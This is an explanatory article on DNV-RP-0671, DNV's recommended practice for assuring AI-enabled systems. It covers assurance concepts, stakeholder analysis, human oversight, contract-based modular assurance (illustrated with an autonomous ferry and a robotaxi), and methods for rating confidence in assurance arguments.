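# DNV-RP-0671: DNV's recommended practice for assuring AI-enabled systems

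## What DNV-RP-0671 is and what it covers

DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) is a 73-page guidance document on how to establish justified confidence in a system that contains artificial intelligence. DNV is a Norwegian company that classifies ships (checks their design and condition against technical rules), certifies products and management systems, and advises energy companies on risk. It had about 15,000 employees and worked in more than 100 countries, according to *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (2025), a talk presenting the document by Hafver, a DNV research scientist.

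RP stands for recommended practice, DNV's term for a guidance document that is not binding by itself. A company can write it into its own procedures, or a buyer and a supplier can name it in a contract. Oil Review Middle East's *DNV GL releases new recommended practice (RP) for subsea pumping systems* mentions this contractual use for an earlier DNV practice. Regulators can also give such documents weight without making them compulsory. In *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a DNV report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) explain that the regulator's rules refer to many industry standards. Most companies follow these standards because a company that departs from one must show that its alternative is at least as good. DNV-RP-0671 had no such standing in Norwegian petroleum at the end of 2024. Markussen and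 colleagues found no standard or guideline specific to the safe use of AI in that industry, and proposed that the companies write one together.

### Assurance, testing, certification and compliance

DNV's researchers define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", a definition taken from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. A claim is a statement about the system that evidence can support or refute, such as "the ferry keeps a safe distance". For confidence to be justified, someone must be able to lay out the reasons for it so that others can examine them. A ferry operator who only feels sure of a new navigation system after one quiet summer does not yet have assurance.

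In *Building Confidence*, Haugen (2025) also distinguishes assurance from risk management, and confidence from trust. Assurance produces knowledge about a system, whereas risk management also intervenes in the world, for instance by redesigning the ferry or keeping it in port in bad weather. A demonstration of capability can merit confidence, while trust depends on an agent's intentions and takes time to earn. On Haugen's terms, an assurance method can directly deliver confidence, although DNV's publicity promises to close a "trust gap".

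Testing provides evidence for assurance but cannot replace it. Suppose the ferry completes a thousand simulated crossings without a near miss. This result supports the claim about safe distance only if the simulator resembles the real fjord and the crossings include difficult traffic, and somebody has to argue that both are true. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024), established methods such as tests, simulations and hazard analyses produce results, and the assurance argument refers to those results and justifies the choice of method.

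Computer Weekly describes certification as an independent body signing off that a system reaches certain standards. DNV (2023) points out that its conventional certificates normally run for three to five years, while every data point that an AI-enabled system collects could invalidate one. This reasoning applies most directly to systems that keep learning in service, because a model with fixed parameters does not change between updates, although the conditions around it may. Organisations also use the term "assurance" differently. The British government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, described in UKAuthority's *DSIT unveils portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, treats certification, conformity assessment and performance testing as kinds of assurance, while DNV treats them as possible contributions to an argument.

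An assurer can turn a legal requirement into a claim and gather evidence for it, but the practice offers no legal advice, and a system that complies with the law may still perform badly. Compliance with a technical standard is not always enough either. Haugen observes that engineers often stop their justification there, which is reasonable when the standard is based on good industry practice. AI is so new that there may be no such practice to base a standard on, in which case the justification has to go further.

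### Origins and editions

DNV-RP-0671 draws partly on ideas from offshore oil and gas. In 2018 a consortium of operators, suppliers and universities, with the Norwegian petroleum safety regulator as observer, began the Safety 4.0 project. DNV's task, according to its *Safety demonstration framework for novel subsea solutions*, was to develop a common way to demonstrate that new subsea technology is safe. Lundteigen (2019), in *Demonstrating safety of novel subsea technologies*, put the budget at 19 million Norwegian kroner, 9 million of it from the Research Council of Norway.

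The problem appears in one of the project's cases, which concerns subsea well valves that must close in an emergency. Norwegian regulations mostly state the required result, but the standards and guidelines behind them prescribe a valve that a spring moves to its safe position when power is lost. An all-electric valve can use a motor and a subsea battery instead of the spring. Lundteigen noted that it offers much better diagnostics and also fails in different ways. A checklist that asks for a spring cannot show whether such a valve is as safe as the old one, so its maker has to argue from the purpose of the requirement, with evidence about the new ways of failing. AI puts engineers in a similar position because, as Markussen and colleagues observe, the petroleum industry's existing guidance on software risk was not written with AI in mind.

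Van der Meulen (2022), in the mailing-list post *Book*, announced on 1 June 2022 that Safety 4.0 had just finished and had produced a set of guidelines, a textbook and a lecture course. DNV arranged the guidelines in four parts, the last of which explains how to build a structured argument that gives "justified confidence" in a solution's safety. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, name both DNV's earlier work on software-dependent subsea facilities and DNV-RP-0671 among the foundations of their method. This places the two in one line of work, but it does not show which Safety 4.0 results were used in which part of the practice.

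Frank Børre Pedersen, a programme director in DNV's research department, announced the practice in January 2023 in a World Economic Forum article, *How to trust systems with AI inside*. He presented it as a response to customers' need for trust and to the coming EU AI Act, which gave no specific guidance on how to demonstrate conformity. He also argued that conventional quality assurance and testing were no longer sufficient after the arrival of ChatGPT. DNV planned to seek outside comments on the practice in the first quarter of that year. The finished edition is dated 1 September 2023, and DNV launched it publicly on 31 October as part of a suite of nine new or updated practices on data, sensors, algorithms and digital twins.

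That edition appears to be the only one, and a standards catalogue still listed it as current in June 2026. On 25 March 2026, DNV (2026) released a position paper with almost the same title, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, which sets out the company's views and is not a revision of the recommended practice.

DNV provides the full text free, but only to people with an account on its Veracity platform and a subscription to the standards library there. Anyone can read the scope statement in the catalogue. The definitions, ethical principles and assurance principles below are publicly available in *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, a summary in the magazine Operations Engineer that closely follows the document's wording.

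### Scope

According to its scope statement, DNV-RP-0671 covers four topics. The first is how to strengthen knowledge of a system's properties and behaviour, and so raise confidence that the system meets expectations. The second is how to develop requirements for the particular case, and the third is how to show compliance with those requirements and with applicable standards throughout the system's lifecycle. The fourth is methodological detail, including guidance on probabilistic models and on knowledge strength, a judgement of how well the available knowledge supports a claim.

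Hafver explains that the practice sets requirements for the assurance process, which in turn establishes case-specific requirements for the AI components, their use and the collection of evidence. An engineer must therefore work out how accurate a pedestrian detector needs to be, based on its purpose and who its mistakes would harm. This lets one document serve both ships and web shops, but two competent teams could follow the same process and set different thresholds.

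DNV-RP-0671 entirely excludes the assurance of organisations involved in AI-enabled systems, including their management systems and work processes. It covers the detector and the car it is part of, but not the manufacturer's procedures for approving software. A manufacturer with exemplary procedures can still ship a poor detector, and a sound assurance case for one product doesn't show how well the manufacturer runs the rest of its business.

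### What counts as AI

DNV defines AI broadly to include technologies that generate content, predictions, recommendations or decisions through "learnt transformations of data or other forms of automated reasoning". An AI component is a distinct unit of software that performs a specific task within a larger system. Developers build it from models, data and algorithms, and implement it in a particular programming language on particular hardware. According to Operations Engineer's summary, it differs from other software because it can imitate human mental abilities by learning, reasoning, perceiving or making decisions. An AI-enabled system is any system that contains or relies on one or more AI components. It may be physical, like a wind turbine, or purely digital. The system's users and operators count among the parts that an AI component interacts with, and bystanders count as part of its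 environment.

DNV uses a customer-support chatbot as an example of an AI-enabled system. The language-processing software is the AI component. The system also includes the company's order records, the staff who take over difficult conversations, and the customers. Because the definition includes the words "or relies on", a firm that rents its language model from another company still operates an AI-enabled system.

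A driving aid with computer vision is another example. The software performs a perception task, recognising pedestrians in camera images. It is one component of an AI-enabled system that also includes the camera, the brakes, the car and the driver. Recognition accuracy is a characteristic of the software, but the consequences of missing a pedestrian depend on the rest of the system, including whether the software only sounds a warning or applies the brakes.

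The physics simulation with no learned part is harder to classify. A program that calculates the stress in a ship's hull by solving equations generates predictions, so it meets the first half of the definition. Its lack of learning does not rule it out, since "other forms of automated reasoning" can include systems that follow hand-written rules, and Pedersen (2024), in *Trustworthy and Responsible AI*, counts rule-based systems as AI. But a numerical solver does not plausibly mimic perception or decision-making, and if its arithmetic counted as reasoning, almost all engineering software would be AI. The better reading therefore excludes it. The answer changes if the builder replaces part of the solver with a model trained on earlier results, or adds rules that use the stress figures to decide when the ship should slow down.

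Uncertainty about what falls within DNV's definition matters little in practice. Meeting the definition creates no legal duty, and McGeorge and Glomsrud hold that the same modular approach to risk suits any complex system, autonomous or not. A simulation that is not AI can still provide evidence about an AI component in an assurance case.

### Trustworthy AI and responsible management

DNV distinguishes trustworthy AI from responsible management, two goals that publicity for AI often conflates. Trustworthy AI concerns the system's characteristics, such as accuracy, robustness and security. It also includes the social side of assurance, which involves consulting stakeholders, ranking competing characteristics and negotiating trade-offs. Responsible management concerns the ethical and societal issues people consider when they design, develop and deploy AI.

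The second goal requires some statement of what society values, so the practice adopts five ethical principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four are the standard principles of medical ethics. Explicability usually means that people can understand how a system reaches its results and can hold someone answerable for them. Autonomy, as an ethical principle, ordinarily means people's freedom to decide for themselves. DNV also uses the word for an AI component's capacity to act without human supervision, and a machine with more of that capacity may reduce people's freedom to decide.

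The chatbot's trustworthiness depends on whether it gives correct answers and protects customers' data, while responsible management includes deciding whether the company should steer people in financial distress towards it at all. The two overlap. Hafver's example of a trade-off between accuracy and privacy is a matter for negotiation between stakeholders, but it also bears on justice and harm. The distinction is most useful as a reminder to ask whether a system's use is fair to people who weren't consulted, which a team can fail to do even when everyone it consulted is satisfied with the system's performance.

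### Six principles and their users

DNV bases its approach to assurance on six principles:

1. Stakeholder focus means that the assurer identifies who has an interest in the system and concentrates on what matters to them.
2. Evidence-based argumentation means that the assurer structures knowledge about the system as claims, with the reasoning and evidence for each.
3. A systems approach means studying the whole system in its different contexts, because some behaviour emerges only when the parts interact.
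4. A risk-based approach directs effort to the points where uncertainty and gaps in knowledge could most affect stakeholders' interests.
5. Modularity means dividing the system and the argument into parts, which keeps complexity manageable and lets several parties collaborate.
6. A lifecycle perspective means that assurance protects stakeholders' interests for as long as the system exists, through every update.

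Most of these have forerunners in the subsea project. Lundteigen's 2019 plan already included reusable safety-argument modules, a lifecycle perspective and a concept of risk based on uncertainty. DNV's *Safety 4.0 Project* also aims to develop methods for complex systems in which failures emerge from interdependence. The larger change is that stakeholders may care about more than safety, which was the focus of Safety 4.0, so the AI practice also has to accommodate privacy, bias and conflicts between legitimate interests.

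Two of the principles, a systems approach and modularity, are in tension. A systems approach means looking for problems in how the parts interact, while modularity means having different people examine the parts separately. DNV addresses this with the assurance contract, which records what each part guarantees and what it assumes about the others.

DNV offers the practice to any organisation that develops, sells, integrates, uses, operates, depends on or is affected by AI, according to its web page *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*. Hafver says the user finishes the process with an assurance module, which contains the claims, argument and evidence for the part of the system that user is responsible for. A developer might produce one module for a pedestrian detector, and a carmaker another for the braking system that relies on it. A buyer can ask for these modules before signing a contract.

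Affected parties are in a weaker position. A residents' group on a ferry route can state its concerns and draft the claims it wants someone to substantiate, but the developer and the operator hold most of the evidence. McGeorge and Glomsrud report that responsibility in DNV's own autonomous ferry project lay with several parties who were not necessarily willing to disclose all details even to each other.

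## Describing the system, its people and its parts

According to Operations Engineer's summary, people can understand how an AI component's accuracy, robustness or bias affects stakeholders only at the level of the whole system. For example, if the pedestrian detector often misses people in wheelchairs, this bias could lead to a death outside a hospital but would harm nobody on a fenced test track. The danger is also greater in a car that relies on the camera alone than in one that also has radar.

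Hafver distinguishes testing the AI from testing the system that contains it. Markussen and colleagues, in a report for Havtil, the Norwegian offshore regulator, add that qualifying an AI model as an independent module is not enough, because introducing it may force changes elsewhere in the system. For example, if AI takes over a control function, an emergency shutdown that an operator used to trigger may have to become automatic, with new sensors and more advanced logic.

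### The boundary and the stakeholders

How much an assurer has to examine depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. DNV worked on this question in TRUSST, a research project about a small autonomous passenger ferry in Trondheim. DNV's *Autonomous urban mobility* places the ferries, the docking and charging stations, the communication network, the remote support centre and the digital twin (a computer model of the system) inside the boundary. People, the natural environment and wildlife are outside it, but the project also looks at what they require. With this boundary, the assurer has to show what the ferry does when its radio link to the support centre fails, which would be someone else's responsibility if the boundary were drawn at the hull.

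TRUSST had its own framework, Assurance of Digital Assets, which is separate from DNV-RP-0671 but begins in a similar way. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) describes its opening steps. The analysts describe the ferry and its intended use, then draw a diagram of everything around it and how those things relate. They use this diagram to list the stakeholders, study each one's needs and concerns, and work out which losses and hazards the ferry must avoid. Starting from a diagram makes the list more likely to include people who would not attend project meetings.

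Glomsrud and Bach (2023), in *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)*, sort the ferry's stakeholders by how strongly an accident or near miss would affect them. Passengers, remote operators, other vessels, swimmers and kayakers are the most exposed, followed by developers and suppliers, then investors, regulators and insurers. Glomsrud and Bach concentrate on passengers, who in their view face the highest risk and can also end the project by refusing to board. Bystanders such as kayakers can't end it that way, which is a good reason to list them separately from customers.

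The assurer turns these interests into claims. Pedersen explains that the parties then check the claims against their interests and can correct any that are unjust or irrelevant. The conflict between accuracy and privacy also arises on the ferry, which Glomsrud and Bach warn may collect personal data unintentionally. A sharper camera might detect a swimmer sooner, but it would also record the faces of people on the quay. The parties could agree that the ferry deletes its images after ten minutes, and this limit would become a requirement with its own evidence. It would also leave accident investigators with fewer images. Assurance can show the drawbacks of each option, but the parties must decide how much privacy to give up for safety.

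### Agency

The effect of an AI component also depends on its agency, which DNV divides into use, authority and autonomy. Use is how people and the rest of the system interact with the component. Authority is its power in relation to people and other components, which determines, for instance, whether the navigation software or the remote operator prevails when they disagree. Autonomy is how far it can decide or act on its own perceptions without human supervision and control. These aspects can vary separately. For example, a program that only recommends maintenance dates has little authority but may run for months without anyone checking its reasoning.

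A component has more agency when it has more authority and autonomy and less human oversight. AI often performs tasks that are difficult to do by other means, or does them better or faster than people can, and in such cases more agency may reduce the overall risk. DNV therefore rejects keeping agency low as a general rule.

The pedestrian detector shows why. If the software only sounds a warning and the driver takes a second to react, a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres before the brakes engage. Software that brakes directly removes that delay, but it also brakes when it mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, which endangers the car behind. To judge which design is safer, the assurer has to compare how often each error occurs and how severe its consequences are.

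### Human oversight in the Havtil report

Markussen and colleagues reviewed research on how people supervise automation, and their findings give reason to doubt human oversight as a general remedy. Operators who no longer take part in processing information and making decisions, known as being "out of the loop", struggle to keep track of the situation. They tend to assume that everything is fine and that the system is probably right, the second of which is called automation bias. When the automation fails, they may have to catch up on its current state while trying to regain control. The more capable and reliable the system, the less likely the operator is to take over in a critical situation.

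An operator's understanding of an AI system goes out of date when the system learns or receives frequent updates. Large language models can present a plan so convincingly that people agree with it instead of examining it. Markussen and colleagues warn that operators may become trained "button pushers" who accept whatever the system proposes.

Better design can help, and here the report distinguishes explainability from transparency. Explainability gives the operator the reasons behind an output, usually afterwards, which helps them understand when the system works and when it does not. Transparency shows the operator in real time how the system perceives the situation and what it is about to do. A remote ferry operator with ten seconds to act needs to see that the software has not detected a kayak. An explanation of how the software classifies small boats is more useful in training.

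Both kinds of information come from the AI-enabled system itself, so they may be wrong when it is wrong. In a situation outside the AI's training, there may be no alarm. Markussen and colleagues therefore want people to be able to detect an unsafe state independently of the AI. An operator might compare its advice with that of a tool built on another technology, or read measurements directly from the process. The second method requires deep knowledge of the process, which, according to the report, is usually more valuable than knowledge of how the AI works. Even measurements may not be independent, because a software fault can corrupt them for both the AI and the operator. A manual override that runs on the same hardware as the AI is not an independent barrier either.

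Safety standards limit how much risk reduction analysts can credit to human intervention. They express the value of a barrier as a risk reduction factor, the number by which the barrier divides the frequency of a dangerous outcome. Markussen and colleagues report that the standards recommend a factor of no more than 10 for a barrier that a person must activate. If a safety-critical control function has no demonstrated safety integrity level (a graded measure of reliability), analysts must assume that it will have a dangerous undetected fault more than once every ten years. They therefore cannot claim a dangerous outcome rate below once in a hundred years if an operator is the only barrier.

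An operator is better able to catch an AI system's errors when the operator's information is independent of the AI's. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system gives a dangerous instruction in 1 of every 1,000 operations, and that an operator with independent information catches nine out of ten of these errors. A dangerous instruction then gets through in 1 of every 10,000 operations. If the operator relies on the same faulty data as the AI, the instruction looks correct on the display and the rate stays near 1 in 1,000.

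Many real cases would fall between these two. If a share s of the errors comes from data the operator also uses, and the operator misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, the remaining error rate is 1/1,000 × (s + (1 − s)/10). With s = 0.2, that is about 1 in 3,600, so the operator reduces the error rate by a factor of about 3.6 instead of 10.

Markussen and colleagues conclude that the industry should explore further automation of independent barriers. Their conclusion agrees with DNV's point that more human involvement is not always safer, but the automation they mean is separate from the AI. Such automation works best where a few measurements, such as pressure and temperature, define the safe state and a shutdown is harmless. Ships are often harder to protect this way. The report mentions that a total shutdown is not a safe state for dynamic positioning, which uses thrusters to hold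 a drilling rig in place.

### Modules and contracts

Describing a system often involves more than one company. One firm may supply a ferry's sensors, another its route planning and a third its thrusters. Under DNV-RP-0671, each firm produces its own assurance module, and assurance contracts keep the modules consistent. The planning firm needs to know how accurate the sensor data will be and under what conditions, but it does not need the sensor firm's source code.

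McGeorge and Glomsrud developed this idea further in 2025, two years after DNV published the practice. Their method borrows from contract-based design, a technique from software engineering. The analyst chooses a system to start from, which may be a whole city's transport or a single component, and treats everything else as its environment. Stakeholders' concerns become guarantees about the system's behaviour. For each guarantee G, the analyst lists the assumptions A about the environment that must be true for G to hold. A and G form a contract, K = (A, G), which the system satisfies if G holds whenever all the assumptions in A hold.

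Under this definition, a contract requires nothing of a component when one of its assumptions is false. If the sensor data stop arriving, a route planner may do anything without breaching a contract that assumes the data will arrive. Engineers who want the ferry to hold its position when this happens have to write another contract for that case.

The analyst then divides the system into parts, gives each part its own contracts, and records the links between them. A link, which McGeorge and Glomsrud call a refinement, states that if a guarantee or assumption holds in one place, a dependent assumption holds in another. Risk lies in the possibility that a contract or a link fails, and the analyst looks for it with two questions:

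- For each contract, could the guarantee fail even if all its assumptions are true?
- For each link, could the guarantee or assumption that others rely on be true while the dependent assumption is false?

The answers lead to safety requirements or to changes in the contracts. The finished assurance case has one module for each contract and one for each link. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) point out that a company can reuse a module without new verification as long as its assumptions do not change. For example, if a new sensor meets the old guarantee, the route planner's module should not need to change.

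### The autonomous ferry

On the Trondheim ferry, the method covers collision avoidance during the crossing. The ferry follows a preset path and adjusts its speed to keep a safe distance from obstacles. Its situational awareness component estimates the positions of the ferry and the obstacles and predicts how the obstacles will move. The motion planning and control system uses these estimates to choose the next setpoint (a target such as a position, heading or speed), and the dynamic positioning system carries it out. The table summarises the contracts that Glomsrud and colleagues drew up.

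| Part | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Person or company deploying the ferry | None listed | The ferry has a valid route and a safe minimum distance in its settings |
| Situational awareness | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour relevant to the location | Data on the ferry and on obstacles are accurate to an agreed level |
| Motion planning and control | The settings are valid, both sets of data are accurate enough, and dynamic positioning reaches the ordered state | The next setpoint keeps the ferry safe, allowing for the other parts' inaccuracies |
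| Dynamic positioning | It receives a setpoint | It brings the ferry to the ordered state with the agreed accuracy |

Motion planning also inherits the whole ferry's guarantee to keep a safe minimum distance from obstacles. It depends on the deployer for its settings, on situational awareness for its data and on dynamic positioning to move the ferry. Glomsrud and colleagues also list ways motion planning itself could cause a collision. It could send no setpoint, order too high or too low a speed, or give a wrong position or heading.

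Suppose situational awareness places a kayak five metres further away than it is. Motion planning chooses a setpoint that would be safe if the data were right, dynamic positioning follows it exactly, and the ferry comes too close. The failure began when situational awareness broke its guarantee on obstacle data, and the other two parts met their contracts.

A swimmer could expose a different fault. If the developers of the situational awareness component assumed that every obstacle would be at least the size of a small boat, the component could miss the swimmer even if it and every other component satisfied their contracts. Testing each component against its own contract would not reveal the error, which is the mismatch between that assumption and the real canal.

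Dynamic positioning might fail more gradually. For example, if the safe distance is 10 metres and the largest errors are 2 metres in the obstacle's position and 1 metre in manoeuvring, motion planning has to aim for 13 metres. If a strong wind raises the manoeuvring error to 4 metres, the real distance could shrink to 7 metres. The companies can improve the thrusters, or have motion planning assume a larger error and slow the ferry down in wind. McGeorge and Glomsrud expect the parties to negotiate such changes, since relaxing an assumption in one component will probably require work on another.

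The project first tried to build a single, undivided assurance case in NOR-STA, a software tool for laying out arguments and rating confidence in each step. McGeorge and Glomsrud found this impractical because the argument needed too many nodes and too many complex dependencies, and because the parties were reluctant to share details. Contracts let the team start with autonomous navigation, where it saw the greatest uncertainty, without first analysing thousands of other components. The team could also take dynamic positioning largely as given, because that system already had its own assurance and a proven track record, though the record may not include operation under commands from an autonomous planner.

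This account covers one project and comes from the people who developed the method. Glomsrud and colleagues worked out the contracts from the perspective of motion planning and left further contracts for the other parts to later rounds. They explain how simulations could test whether a component satisfies its contract, but report no test results. The ferry project therefore shows that engineers can describe a real system this way, but provides no evidence that the method finds more hazards than other methods.

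### The robotaxi and what modules can miss

A robotaxi that is unsure what to do will usually slow down or stop. This is often the safest choice for its passengers and nearby road users, so an assurance case for the vehicle could count it as a success. But if the car stops in front of a fire engine, the person most at risk may be in a burning building several streets away. Tandon et al. (2026) describe incidents, reported by municipalities and in public records, in which this behaviour obstructed traffic and interfered with emergency responses.

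McGeorge and Glomsrud take their robotaxi example from Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which argues that operation without a human driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns. In the example, the needs of a city's emergency services limit what its transport system may do, and the transport system in turn has to limit what each robotaxi may do. So besides a guarantee that protects its occupants and other road users, the robotaxi needs a guarantee that it will stay out of emergency lanes, which an analyst who looked only at the vehicle would have no reason to write.

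The main weakness of a modular approach is that it establishes only the guarantees that somebody thought to write down, even if every contract and every link holds. McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledged in 2024 that contract-based design gives no insight into how a system behaves, and they left it to experts in each field to check that the contracts are complete. In 2025 they added that the analyst needs models of the system that show at least the agency and authority of its parts, because failures that emerge from interactions would be very hard to find without them. They suggested the control diagrams of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a problem of control.

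DNV-RP-0671 concedes that nobody can be sure the assumptions are complete without strong knowledge of the technology, and that this knowledge comes from assuring the system in full. This is sensible but partly circular. In practice the analyst has to work in rounds, starting with the greatest uncertainties and revising the contracts as knowledge improves. The method includes no rule for when to stop.

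It also needs somebody to take responsibility for the higher levels. DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance* attributes most AI failures to hidden risks and biases, unclear responsibilities or unexpected interactions, but gives no figures to support this. A robotaxi company can assure its own vehicles, but it cannot decide alone how a city's traffic should give way to an ambulance. Unless the city or its emergency services take part in the analysis, the company has to guess what they need.

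## Arguing from evidence to a claim

Once the parties have agreed what a system and its parts must do, someone has to show that these requirements are met. DNV-RP-0671 requires an assurance argument made up of claims "substantiated by evidence", a phrase McGeorge and Glomsrud quote from the document.

### From requirement to claim

Haugen describes a claim as a requirement in a different form. The requirement "the car must stop for pedestrians", which instructs the designers, becomes the claim "the car stops for pedestrians". This claim is still too vague to test, so engineers might refine it to "in daylight, the detector finds at least 99% of pedestrians in time for the car to stop". Haugen accepts such refinements only if they preserve the essence of the original requirement, and this one leaves out driving at night.

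Validation means checking that a claim is the right one for the stakeholders, and verification means checking that the evidence supports it. Suppose the detector finds 99.5% of the pedestrians in a fair test but misses half of those in wheelchairs, who make up 1 in 500 of the people in the images. The evidence verifies the claim, but wheelchair users have good reason to reject it. More tests of the same kind would not help them. They need a separate claim about the detection rate for people in wheelchairs. In Pedersen's account, verified claims are then used to assess whether the system conforms to its requirements.

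A short argument for the 99% claim could use as evidence the record of a test in which the detector found 9,950 of 10,000 pedestrians in daylight images. It could also include an assumption, a statement it relies on without proof, such as that drivers keep the camera lens clean. The test result and the assumption are both premises, the statements from which the argument draws its conclusion. A defeater is a doubt that would undermine the argument if it were true. For instance, the developers may have trained the detector on some of the test images, which would make its score a poor guide to how it handles new ones.

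The test uses images, but the claim is about streets. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose Assurance 2.0 method influenced DNV's researchers, split such a step in two. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) distinguishes a measured claim, which states what the test found, from a useful claim, which states what the finding means for the system. An assessor can usually confirm the measured claim from the test records. The useful claim takes more argument, because somebody has to explain why success on the images carries over to the road.

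According to Haugen, we can gain confidence in a claim by strengthening the case for it, or by searching harder for evidence against it and finding none. Software testing takes the second approach, since it can reveal faults but cannot prove that there are none. A test team can increase the intensity of its work by adding another 10,000 images, or the rigour by asking a second team to check the labels on the existing images. In principle someone can always demand a further justification, so Haugen suggests stopping at statements that need no more support and checking that they fit together. In practice a dispute or a shortage of money may end the search earlier and leave some uncertainty. Rejecting a true claim out of excessive caution can also keep a useful system out of service.

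### System uncertainty and knowledge strength

A claim about something uncertain can still be well supported. According to Operations Engineer, DNV-RP-0671 gives guidance on building a probabilistic model to evaluate how uncertainty about components affects claims about the whole system. It separately discusses knowledge strength as a way to justify confidence in those claims.

In an invented example, a ferry's camera misses 1 kayak in 100 and its radar misses 1 in 50. If these misses are independent, both sensors miss the same kayak in 1 of every 5,000 encounters. That calculation belongs in the system model. Knowledge strength concerns whether the two miss rates and the assumption of independence are credible. If heavy rain blinds both sensors in 1 of every 500 encounters, the ferry misses kayaks at least ten times as often as the model predicts.

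McGeorge and Glomsrud hold that engineers should use system models, never the argument, to work out how uncertainty about components affects the system. The argument should establish whether people can rely on a guarantee as stated, including its stated uncertainty. For example, after thousands of rolls, a casino has strong knowledge that a die shows a six about one time in six, although nobody can predict the next roll. A forecast of one collision per million crossings for a new navigation system sounds far more reassuring, but it may be little more than a guess.

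Haugen measures the strength of knowledge by its objectivity, which covers how people produced the evidence, how they reasoned about it, and whether experts with different skills agree. Judging the reasoning includes considering the assessors' interests and their independence from the developer. McGeorge and Glomsrud add that strong knowledge must be relevant and sufficient. For example, a careful, impartial test of the wrong camera would be objective but irrelevant, so the knowledge would be weak. They found little about relevance or sufficiency in other standards, but say DNV-RP-0671 has explicit requirements for both.

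### Integrity levels

Many safety standards prescribe in advance how rigorous the development work and evidence must be, based on a level that engineers assign according to the risk a function presents. IEC 61508, for programmable electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels. DO-178C has five comparable levels for aircraft software, and ISO 26262 has four for cars.

McGeorge and Glomsrud avoid such schemes because the schemes depend on past experience of which methods are good enough, and that experience may no longer apply when technology and its uses change fast. Code reviews, for example, can reveal a lot about hand-written braking software but little about a neural network, whose behaviour comes mainly from its training data. So McGeorge and Glomsrud assess the evidence and each step of the argument directly. If the assurance case is strong and objective enough to accept, its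 rigour was sufficient, and if not, the team has more work to do. Haugen also rejects checklist scores and one-dimensional categories, arguing that strength comes from the evidence as a whole.

A defender of fixed levels could answer that direct judgement comes too late and depends too much on the assessor. A supplier needs to know what evidence the customer will demand before it sets a price and plans its tests. Two assessors may disagree about the same argument, and one whose client faces a deadline may be lenient. Levels also save effort on low-risk parts. Bloomfield and Rushby, who are not replying to DNV, value such grading because it reduces cost, but they require a logically sound argument at every level and relax only some thresholds for evidence and rigour.

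A contract could combine the two approaches by setting a level as the minimum, so that the supplier can plan, and letting the assessor demand more where AI makes the usual evidence less informative. DNV has good reason not to infer that a neural network is safe just because its developers followed the prescribed steps. However, it has not shown that independent assessors would reach the same verdict without those steps.

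### Three values for a claim

Direct judgement becomes difficult when an argument contains hundreds of claims. Two years after DNV published the practice, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, proposed a method for it. They rate every claim and defeater as true, false or uncertain, and allow a rating of true or false on the evidence only if the knowledge is strong. The assessor starts with the claims at the bottom of the argument, which have no further claims beneath them, and applies four criteria:

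- Direction: the evidence points consistently towards true or false, there is enough of it, it is representative, and somebody has actively looked for counter-evidence.
- Interpretation: the meaning of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial, and somebody has looked for biases and hidden assumptions that could change the conclusion.
- Source: the people who supplied the evidence are trusted and have no conflict of interest, or a trusted party without such a conflict has verified it.
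- Method: the team correctly applied recognised methods, or independent experts examined a new method and found it appropriate.

All four conditions must be met. They are adapted from an older list in risk research, which included the condition that the assumptions seem very reasonable. Haugen objects to relying on such impressions because what seems reasonable depends largely on what the assessor already believes.

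If the knowledge is not strong, the assessor applies a control test. The team may treat a claim as an assumption if it has reliable means to enforce it, or to detect when it fails and respond. A carmaker cannot make drivers clean their cameras, but it can add a sensor that detects dirt and switches the function off. If the team cannot control the matter itself, it may make the argument conditional on somebody else controlling it, provided this is a reasonable demand, and an assurance contract can record the condition. A claim that also fails the control test stays uncertain, though the team can try to break it into smaller claims that are easier to establish.

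Hafver and colleagues then work out the ratings further up the argument using the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", extended to three values, and a rule for steps that need a justification. If B is the justification for reasoning from sub-argument A to conclusion C, then C takes the value of A when B is true and is uncertain otherwise.

| | B true | B uncertain | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
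| A true | C true | C uncertain | C uncertain |
| A uncertain | C uncertain | C uncertain | C uncertain |
| A false | C false | C uncertain | C uncertain |

If the rule simply joined A and B with "and", a false justification would wrongly make the conclusion false. For example, a team that discovers it tested the pedestrian detector with the wrong camera has lost its evidence, but the detector may still be excellent.

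The bottom-left cell needs more care because a false premise does not generally make the conclusion false, a warning Hafver and colleagues credit to Bloomfield and Rushby. "Kari is in Oslo" supports "Kari is in Norway", but if Kari is not in Oslo, she may still be in Norway, for example in Bergen. The rule is therefore safe only if B establishes that A and C are either both true or both false, not merely that A is sufficient for C.

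### The crack-detection tool

Hafver and colleagues demonstrate the method on a machine-learning tool that detects cracks in photographs. Their top claim is that the tool performs on par with a human expert who physically inspects the structure at close range, but the available test compares the tool with experts who examined the same photographs. The argument therefore replaces the top claim with a proxy, that the tool's hit rate on the test images is on par with the experts'. This substitution is justified only if the experts' performance on photographs represents their performance in a physical inspection.

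Hafver and colleagues rate the knowledge about the proxy as strong because the results are clear, statistically valid, and produced by people and methods they trust. For the example, they suppose equally strong knowledge that the test images resemble those collected in real inspections. They treat it as an assumption that the photographs cover at least the areas planned for close-up inspection, since the team can check this.

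The remaining defeater is that experts might generally find more cracks by physical inspection than in images, so the tool may match the experts on photographs only because both miss the same hairline cracks. Because nobody has strong knowledge either way, justification B is uncertain. Although sub-argument A is true, the rule therefore makes the top claim C uncertain.

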